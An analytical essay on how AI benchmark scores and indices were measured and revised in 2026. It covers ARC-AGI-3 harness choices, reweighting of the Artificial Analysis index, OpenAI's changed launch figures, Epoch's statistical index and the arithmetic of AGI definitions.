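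### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing that day with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

Brockman was more careful earlier in the briefing. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term, and an announcement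 this vague is hard to refute.

The foundation published its own results on the same day. It had run Astra with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
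| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both headline figures are the best of six results. Choosing the best matters little for the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, but a lot for the standard harness. Astra did better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

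With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. It averaged 51.7 percent fewer actions per level, so it would probably have done well against the second-best player too. The foundation concluded that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" in action efficiency, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

These two statements are compatible. The foundation said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made the same point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which ARC-AGI-3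 doesn't test.

Still, an organization that builds a new test each time AI solves one can go on denying that AI has reached AGI for a long time. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target", and the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it means the series can show that AI has fallen short of AGI and can't show that AI has reached it.

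The dispute looks different when AI is compared with an average person. In July, OpenAI used the foundation's records of human play to estimate that the average tester would score 48 percent under the ARC-AGI-3 formula (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The formula gives partial credit for unfinished games but deducts credit for extra actions. A player who uses half the baseline number of actions on one level and twice the baseline on another, equally weighted level scores 1.15 and 0.25, for an average of 70 percent.

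By that standard, Astra beat the average tester with either harness, although three of its six scores with the standard harness were below 48 percent. People could cite its 62.7 percent as evidence that AI had matched humans, by comparing it with the average tester's 48 percent, or that it had not, by comparing it with the 100 percent listed for humans.

The second comparison is flawed because the 48 percent is for the 25 public games and Astra's scores are for 55 semi-private ones. It isn't clear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI", but according to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones, which fits the first description. If the policy is right,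 the average tester might score well above 48 percent on the semi-private games. The policy treats a gap of up to 15 points between the two sets as normal. A gap that large would put the average tester at 63 percent, level with Astra under the standard harness but still far below Astra's 99.9 percent.

### What a model may remember between moves

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. The model sees the game, replies with a move, and can write notes that the harness passes on to the next turn. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's reasoning, which outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

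ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models because no company's software gives its own model an advantage. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. When the test came out, Chollet argued more broadly that if ordinary people can handle a new task without special instructions or tools, a general intelligence shouldn't need them either.

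The foundation also had evidence that a harness can hide a model's weakness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game, but in another the model scored zero with or without it. The foundation concluded that much of the intelligence in such a system comes from the people who designed the harness.

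OpenAI objected to the standard harness after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July. It reviewed the model's attempts and found that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

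OpenAI has the better argument for a comparison with people, because human testers remember their earlier reasoning and nobody would measure human intelligence by erasing that memory after every move. The Duke experiment doesn't count against the adapter either, since retaining reasoning and summarizing old conversations are general features that contain no strategy for these games. The comparison would be less fair if the harness gave game-specific advice or let the model write and run its own programs, which the human testers couldn't do.

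The standard harness is still useful for comparing models with each other. It tests whether a model can decide what it will need to know later and write it down, and a company's adapter can make up for a weakness in that skill. Adapters also mean that each company's model runs in different software, so a difference in scores may come from the model or the software. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system scored 99.9 percent, while OpenAI sells a model. But TNW acknowledges that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can turn on, which makes the distinction less important for customers.

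OpenAI gains from the higher figure. But it published its criticism of the harness five weeks before Astra came out, so it didn't invent the argument to defend Astra's score. It did have a motive in July, because Sol had just done badly. The foundation published both results together and now reports them side by side.

Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the standard harness. TNW made this comparison too, but later corrected it. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent, a difference of about 55 points. The nearest comparison with retained reasoning is between Sol's 38.3 percent, on the public games, and Astra's 99.9 percent, a difference of about 62 points. The harness therefore has a large effect on whether Astra reaches the human baseline,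 but a much smaller effect on its lead over its predecessor.

By November, models from several companies scored close to the maximum. The table combines the foundation's results with figures for the standard harness from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The foundation doesn't name the harness for each score in its list, but its figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match Faisal's figures for a provider adapter. The Claude Fable 5.2 figure probably also comes from a provider adapter.

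| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79 percent with the standard harness, instead of 81.2. Claude leads by a clear margin on either figure, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter. The adapter scores are too close to show much about which model is better. The standard scores still separate Claude, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, perhaps because Claude takes better notes. Gemini has nearly the same adapter score as Claude, but without the adapter it is barely above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

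## Which model leads: the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, combines about ten benchmarks into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra went from five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 to level with it within six days. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests and their weights, while the models stayed the same.

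### Three versions in nine days

On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured. The index was then at version 4.1.1, a minor update released in August. Astra came out on September 3 and scored 61, level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis has since rewritten the page that reported Astra's results, but the programmer Simon Willison quoted the original text on the day Astra came out.

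Version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis index followed on September 4. Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was now second, four points above Sol. By September 9 the index was at version 4.3, and Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied at 53.

| | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
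| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |

Every score fell because the new tests are harder. The four older models lost 12 to 14 points each and stayed in the same order. The changes favored Astra but not OpenAI's models in general, since Sol lost the most.

The version history that Artificial Analysis publishes lists what changed:

- Version 4.1.1 gave 34 percent of the weight to agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), 24 percent each to coding and scientific reasoning, and 18 percent to general abilities.
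- Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, at 15 percent, and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, at 10 percent. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Agents and general abilities now had 30 percent each, and coding and scientific reasoning had 20. Artificial Analysis also corrected the answer key of a long-document test and stopped failing slow but correct programs in SciCode, a test of scientific programming.
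- Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer's command line, with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also replaced τ³-Banking, a customer service test, with AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows. The category weights stayed the same.

Terminal-Bench also got a different harness, according to Artificial Analysis's post about version 4.3. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4 percent on the old test and 52.0 percent on the new one. Because the test makes up 10 percent of the index, this change alone lowered the model's index score by about 4 points.

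Judging by published figures, a change in weights accounts for a good part of Astra's four-point gain over Sol in version 4.2. Astra was weak on GDPval-AA, a version of OpenAI's GDPval in which AI judges compare the models' work. GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking appear to have made up the whole agents category in version 4.1.1, with 34 percent of the index weight, but together they had only 15 percent in version 4.2. Readers of the launch-day charts noted that Astra scored 51 on agentic tasks and Sol 58. That seven-point gap lowers Astra's index score relative to Sol's by 2.4 points at a weight of 34 percent, but by only about 1 point at 15 percent.

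The new tests contributed about as much. Astra beat Sol by 5 percentage points on GDP.pdf and by about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase. (Elo is a rating based on pairwise comparisons, as in chess.) If Artificial Analysis already converted Elo ratings as it documents for version 5, where 20 Elo points equal one point on the component, the two new tests gave Astra 1.1 index points more than Sol. Together with the lower weight of the old agent tests, that explains about 2.5 of the four points.

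### What the tie is made of

The table applies the version 4.3 weights to the scores Artificial Analysis has published for the two models at maximum effort. A positive number in the last column means the component helps Astra.

| Component | Weight | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Effect on Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, not hallucinating | 5% | 49 | 27.4 | +1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 59.1 | 52.0 | +0.7 |
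| GDP.pdf | 10% | 33.2 | 26.2 | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 68.5 | 62.2 or less | +0.3 or more |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about 55 | about 60 | about −0.7 |
| Six other components | 55% | | | about −2 |

Some of these entries are approximate. The GDP.pdf scores are from version 4.2, and Astra's fell to 31 percent after Artificial Analysis changed how it sends images to the models. The AutomationBench-AA entry for Fable 5.1 assumes that the two models Artificial Analysis mentions after Astra are in second and third place. Astra's AA-Briefcase rating is an estimate, calculated by adding the gain of about 90 Elo points reported in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) to Sol's earlier rating of 1505, from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The last row is the amount needed to make the two totals equal.

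The largest effect comes from a component with only 5 percent of the weight. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and lets models decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either gets wrong or declines. Astra's rate is 51 percent and Fable 5.1's is 72.6 percent.

A rounded score of 53 can be anything from 52.5 to 53.5, so one model may already be ahead by almost a point. A modest change in weights is enough to reverse even that lead. If Artificial Analysis moved five percentage points of weight from AA-Briefcase to not hallucinating, the latter would count as much as accuracy. Astra would gain 5 percent of 21.6 + 5 points, or about 1.3 index points, on Fable 5.1 and would lead. If the five points went the other way, AA-Briefcase would count for 20 percent, hallucination would drop out, and Fable 5.1 would lead. A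 company that can't check a model's facts might prefer the first set of weights, and one that mainly needs long reports might prefer the second.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular fields, which weight many of the same tests differently. According to its *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 leads by 56 to 55 in finance, 60 to 59 in law, 60 to 57 in strategy and operations, and 58 to 52 in health. None of these four indices includes a coding test, so Astra gets no benefit from Terminal-Bench. Astra cost less than half as much for the same overall score, at $3.26 per task compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1.

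The tie ended in October with version 5 of the index, which dropped GDPval-AA and SciCode, two tests on which Fable 5.1 had led, and added harder tests of coding and scientific work. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 57 on this version. Fable 5.1's best score is 50, at the second-highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. At maximum effort it scores 49.

### Credit for unfinished work

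AutomationBench-AA has 657 office tasks in simulated business applications. Each task has a list of objectives and guardrails, which are things the model must not do. A model that violates a guardrail gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed. The headline score is the average over all tasks. Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model completes every objective without violating a guardrail, which is an "all" rule applied to each task.

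Astra comes first under both rules, with 68.5 percent for partial credit and 41.6 percent for completed tasks, but the models behind it differ. Artificial Analysis names xAI's Grok 4.6 (66.7 percent) and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 (62.2 percent) under partial credit, and Fable 5.1 (32.1 percent) and Opus 5 (28.3 percent) for completed tasks. If these are the second and third places in each case, Grok scores at least 4 points higher than Fable 5.1 under partial credit and at least 3 points lower when every objective must be met.

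An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A completes four tasks out of ten, meets half the objectives in two others and violates a guardrail in the remaining four. It scores 50 percent with partial credit and 40 percent if only completed tasks count. Model B completes two tasks and meets 60 percent of the objectives in each of the other eight, without violations. It scores 68 percent with partial credit and 20 percent if only completed tasks count.

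Partial credit makes sense if a person will check and finish the work. If nobody supervises the workflow, counting only completed tasks is a better measure, because a half-finished workflow may leave a customer's records inconsistent. About 27 of Astra's 68.5 points come from tasks it didn't finish.

Artificial Analysis had adopted partial credit by July 6, when Anthropic's models led the test, and pointed out that this differed from the leaderboard of Zapier, which created the benchmark. There is therefore no reason to think it chose partial credit to help Astra. The choice also makes little difference to the tie. If only completed tasks counted, Astra's 9.5-point lead over Fable 5.1 would be worth 0.5 index points, compared with 0.3 or more under partial credit.

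In the same index, GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. Astra passes about 31 percent of the tasks. With about 13 criteria per task, a model would get roughly that score if it met each criterion independently 91 percent of the time. The criteria are not actually independent, so Astra may meet fewer than 91 percent of them, but partial credit could still raise its GDP.pdf score by tens of points and its index score by several. An index score of 53 is therefore not a share of anything, and is useful only for comparing models on the same version of the index.

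By late November, different models led different measures in Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had the highest score, at 79.3 percent, and Gemini 4 Carbon completed the most objectives, at 94 percent, if violations are ignored. Gemma 3 27B, a small and much older Google model, had the fewest violations, probably because it got little done.

### Was the index changed to fit Astra?

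Artificial Analysis says it changed the index in September partly because GPQA Diamond was saturated and partly because private tests, whose questions or answers developers can't see, make it harder to train a model for the index. Private tests' share of the weight rose from 20 percent in version 4.1 to 40 percent in version 4.2 and 45 percent in version 4.3. The company had also been working on version 5 for months. It says it held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, then decided that progress "in the past weeks" called for an immediate update.

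On launch day, the index showed no improvement from Sol to Astra, while other benchmarks and many users' impressions showed a large one. Critics in online discussions accused Artificial Analysis of rushing out a revision because this result made its index look bad. Some of them agreed that the old index had underrated Astra but still objected to fixing it this way.

The evidence supports Artificial Analysis on the choice of tests. It had published AA-Briefcase results before Astra came out and AutomationBench-AA results in July. Fable 5.1's 91.4 percent on the old Terminal-Bench left little room for better models to score higher. Version 4.2 also kept Fable 5.1 in first place, which would be odd if the aim had been to please OpenAI. But the stated reasons don't explain every weight. GDP.pdf got 10 percent even though it is public and so does nothing to prevent gaming, and a different weight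 would have been just as easy to justify.

The critics have a stronger case on timing. Artificial Analysis admits that it brought the update forward because of recent events, the most recent being Astra's launch the day before. One commenter defended revising a test after odd results, since that is how researchers discover flaws in their experiments. But people rarely look for flaws when they get the results they expected. If the old index had overrated Astra by five points, its users might not have noticed, and the tests might have stayed in place until version 5.

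The public record doesn't show when Artificial Analysis settled on the weights for version 4.2, or whether it would have released the update that week if Astra had scored 66. A dated draft from before September 3 would answer the first question. The public record also doesn't include Astra's score after each separate change, so outsiders can only estimate which change mattered most. Artificial Analysis puts the statistical uncertainty of the index at less than 1 percent in either direction, but that figure comes from repeating the same tests and doesn't account for the choice of tests.

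The company's separate Coding Agent Index, which tests models together with their own coding software, changed in the same way. At launch, Astra scored 67 and Fable 5.1 scored 70, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. By September 9, both scored 62, and Astra's lead over Sol had grown from 2 points to 7. Artificial Analysis attributes much of that lead to the new Terminal-Bench, where Astra scored 56 percent and Sol 37.

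### OpenAI's own numbers

OpenAI was revising its published results for Astra during the same days. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement. OpenAI first published the announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern on September 3, withdrew it for reasons the company said were unrelated to the scores, and republished it later that afternoon with different figures. By the evening of September 4, the company had changed several of those figures again.

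| | First version | Late afternoon, Sept. 3 | Sept. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Internal version of ExploitBench, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, stayed at 97.6 percent throughout, while its lead over Fable 5.1 went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15. The hallucination figures come from an internal OpenAI test, not from AA-Omniscience. When OpenAI revised both figures down, Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to almost five times, but the difference between them shrank from 8 points to 7.4.

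Other changes didn't favor Astra. On the internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, OpenAI doubled the score of Astra's predecessor. It then considered undoing this because the higher score came from a reasoning setting that customers can't buy. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI raised Fable 5.1's score from 56.6 to 58.1 percent and Opus 5's from 54.5 to 56.4 percent. Two changes helped Astra a little. One of its coding scores rose from 57.7 to 57.9 percent, and its ARC-AGI-3 score was higher in the published announcement than in the draft that journalists received.

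OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact copy of the model, the software around it and the run. It said its fixes gave the best estimate of what the available models can do. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, said late changes are common before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University were more suspicious. They said a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better marketing figures, and that OpenAI's technical documentation gives barely any detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

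The ExploitBench and HealthBench changes don't fit a consistent attempt to flatter Astra, and OpenAI reversed the hallucination change within about a day, so the changes look more like the result of a hurried launch than a plan. However, according to a note in the announcement, scores are "the maximum at any effort". This tends to benefit whichever model OpenAI tests at the most effort settings, even if every individual result is correct.

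### Weights estimated from the data

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no weights for anyone to choose. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model at the same time, from all the available scores. The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

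expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, measured by its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. Two benchmarks in Epoch's data, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

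The benchmarks still have unequal influence, but it depends on the data. From Epoch's formulas, the influence of one benchmark on a model's ECI is roughly proportional to

α² × s(1 − s) / σ²

where s is the model's expected score and σ measures how noisy the benchmark's results are. The term s(1 − s) is largest at 50 percent and shrinks toward zero as scores approach 0 or 100. With the same slope and noise, a benchmark on which a model scores 91 percent has about a third of the influence of one on which it scores 52 percent. A saturated test thus fades out without anyone having to decide when to drop it, and a harder test can enter without lowering every model's score. Under this method Artificial Analysis would have had less need for an urgent update in September.

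Epoch AI still has to choose the benchmarks, and its *Overview* counts 41. It looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, though these aims can conflict. It leaves out Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. This rules out the Elo versions of AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, which together had a quarter of the weight in version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. The formula also treats results as independent once a model's capability is known, so if two benchmarks are nearly identical, it counts the same evidence almost twice.

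Using one number for capability is also a choice. Epoch's method gives the most influence to benchmarks that agree with the rest, and a test of an unusual skill will tend to get a shallow slope or a high noise estimate. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. This method is reasonable for measuring what the benchmarks have in common, but a buyer who cares mostly about hallucinations is better served by deliberately choosing how much weight to give them. Critics also doubt that scores on chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all follow the same S-shaped curve.

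Epoch also decides which scores to accept. Some come from developers, who may publish only favorable results. Epoch tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to get an ECI, which becomes harder for the best models as they score above 90 percent on more tests.

Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the ECI's method, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, though Epoch alone controls the index. No one sets the weights by hand, so tilting the ECI toward Google's models would be hard except through the choice of benchmarks and scores.

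Epoch fits all the results together, so a model's ECI can shift slightly when Epoch adds results for other models. It publishes a 90 percent credible interval for each model, which shows when a lead is too small to mean much. The interval covers noise in the results of the 41 benchmarks Epoch uses, but a different set of benchmarks could put another model first.

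## How close a model is to AGI: scores across cognitive domains

The Artificial Analysis and Epoch indices rank models against each other, so neither can show how far the leading model is from artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a score on which 100 percent means AGI, defined as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. The 33 researchers who wrote it include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the skeptic Gary Marcus, who disagree about much else.

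### Ten abilities at ten percent each

The ten cognitive domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by analyzing which scores rise and fall together when people take many different tests, and most current IQ tests follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as movement and touch, and weighted the remaining ten domains equally. The table shows the scores as percentages of full marks.

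| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving knowledge | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

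Each domain is divided into narrower abilities that are scored separately. In retrieval, GPT-5 got four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for not making things up. Speed consists of ten tests worth one point each. GPT-5 got the points for reading, writing and arithmetic but none for the other seven, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer.

The scoring tables list 47 narrower abilities. GPT-5 has full marks on 21, partial marks on 8 and no marks on 18. It therefore fails a rule that requires full marks on most of the abilities, but passes one that requires at least partial marks on most of them.

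Some of the zeros come from strict cut-offs. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, although Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that it scored 70.8 percent on part of a spatial reasoning test where people average 88.9 percent. It also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, because it invented answers to more than 30 percent of the questions in a test of obscure facts. Anthropic's models did far better on that test, so a Claude model of the time might have had a different profile of scores.

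The score of zero for storing new information is better supported, because GPT-5 does not change after training and starts each session without having learned anything from the last one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples, and invite people to grade models with the best tests available, rather than supplying a fixed test. This keeps the definition from going out of date and makes it harder for companies to train for it, but two graders can arrive at different totals for the same model.

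### The same profile under other rules

GPT-5's score of 57 percent is an arithmetic mean. The next table recalculates it using other means and the minimum. The middle columns replace the zero for memory storage with a small positive value. The last column combines the two long-term memory domains into one.

| | Zero kept | Floor of one millionth | Floor of 1% | Memory domains merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
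| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 57% | 57% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 15% | 39% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0.001% | 9% | 46% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0.0001% | 1% | 20% |

The geometric mean is 15 percent with a floor of one millionth and 39 percent with a floor of 1 percent, although both floors mean "practically nothing". No memory test could show which floor is right. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the storage score as "near 0%" in one place and report it as 0 percent in their tables. This difference does not affect their total, but it would greatly change a geometric mean.

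Merging the memory domains has an even larger effect. GPT-5 scored 0 on storage and 40 on retrieval, so a combined domain that weights them equally scores 20. No domain then scores zero, so the geometric mean rises from 0 to 54 percent without any floor. The arithmetic mean also rises, because memory, GPT-5's weakest area, now has a ninth of the weight instead of a fifth.

An earlier list of human abilities from the same theory, reprinted in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), sets a precedent for merging long-term storage and retrieval into one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues also draw on later versions of the theory, and they have a good reason to separate the two, because a model can be fluent with what it learned in training but unable to learn anything afterwards. But a rule that gives either 0 or 54 percent depending on whether psychologists separate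 storage from retrieval is a poor measure of distance from AGI.

The arithmetic mean is much less sensitive to moderate changes in the weights. Doubling the weight of memory storage lowers GPT-5's total to 52 percent, and doubling the weight of mathematics raises it to 61. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because a model with 90 percent on speed and nothing on memory storage would still get nine points for speed. That is a fair criticism of what the total means, but other reasonable weights would still put GPT-5 near the middle of the scale.

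Including physical abilities changes the score more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that draws on the same theory but gives half the weight to a single domain for sensing and movement. An AI with full marks for every mental ability and no ability to move would score 50 percent on this measure, though it could score 100 percent under the 2025 definition.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists had settled the structure of abilities before Hendrycks and colleagues used it. This limited the team's freedom to choose abilities that suited them, and it means nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing how a model did. The weights and the adaptation of human tests to machines came later, without this protection.

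### The area under the curve

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean makes uneven models look more general than they are. Instead of choosing another mean, he uses a whole range of them. He calculates the generalized mean M(p) for every p from −1, the harmonic mean, to 1, the arithmetic mean, and takes the average height of the resulting curve:

area = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

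A model with the same score in every domain has a flat curve, so the area under the curve equals the model's ordinary average. The curve falls faster toward the left when the scores are more uneven. The table gives Fourati's results.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| p = 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| p = −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
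| Area under the curve | 7% | 24% |

He starts from 58 percent for GPT-5, although the subscores in his appendix add up to 57. He also needs a floor for the scores, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. With the floor in his printed formula, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 10 percent. The 16 percent he reports matches a floor of one millionth of full marks, which is a hundred times higher than the printed one.

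The area partly solves the problem of the floor. For the 57 percent profile, the area is 22 percent if the zero stays a zero and 23 percent with a floor of one millionth, so tiny floors hardly matter. But it is 36 percent with a floor of 1 percent, and 54 percent with the memory domains merged.

Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, but its area would rise by about 30 points, to about 54 percent. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the area rose by 17 points. For a profile like GPT-5's, the area depends mostly on whether any score is close to zero.

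Fourati supports his measure by comparing its results with benchmark scores. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10 and 18 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, closer to the 24 percent his measure gives the model than to 58 percent. GPT-4's result of 7 percent is also close to its 6 percent on a hard collection of reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's scores depend on how hard its makers chose to make it, and he uses a different benchmark for each model. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but few people would conclude that it is 95.8 percent of the way to AGI.

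For later models, Fourati replaces the ten domains with 17 benchmarks that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro has an area of 67 percent. The means below come from the same 17 scores.

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 67% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58% | 40% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 42% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 36% | 7% |

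Gemini 3 Pro leads under all three rules, but the order of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on the rule. GPT-5.1 has the higher average, but it scored only 1.0 percent on a set of contest mathematics problems and 3.5 percent on a test of finding things on a computer screen. Claude scored 1.6 percent and 36.2 percent on the same tests.

The mathematics problems lower the score of every model except Gemini 3 Pro, but a typical well-educated adult would presumably fail nearly all of them too. A rule that penalizes a model for its weakest component makes sense only if general intelligence requires every component on the list. One can argue that it requires memory, but contest mathematics is a specialty. Gemini 3 Pro's 67 percent is also not comparable with GPT-5's 24 percent, because none of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model keeps learning. Fourati himself warns that such a score measures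 progress toward AGI only if the tests cover every essential ability.

### Does the weakest part set the limit?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its worst parts, and Khoja and Hiscott write that the whole system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". Taken literally, this means a model's overall score should be its lowest domain score, which was zero for GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless average the domains. They call the total a convenience that could mislead, and recommend publishing all the domain scores with it. Their example is a model that scores 90 percent overall, with full marks in every domain except memory storage, where it scores zero. Such a model would be highly capable but would remember nothing from one day to the next.

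Fourati adds evidence from psychology that people's reasoning depends on working memory, and that people who do well in one area tend to do well in others. But a correlation between abilities does not show that the weakest one holds back the rest. GPT-5's scores also count against such a general rule, since it scored zero on memory storage but got full marks in mathematics, reading and writing.

Strict rules also produce wrong results for some people. A deaf adult might score close to zero on hearing, and a geometric mean would then greatly lower the overall score even if the person did well in the other nine domains. A measure of general intelligence should not do that. The weakest domain limits performance on work that needs it, so a lack of long-term memory matters a great deal for a job that builds on last month's meetings but very little for translating a letter.

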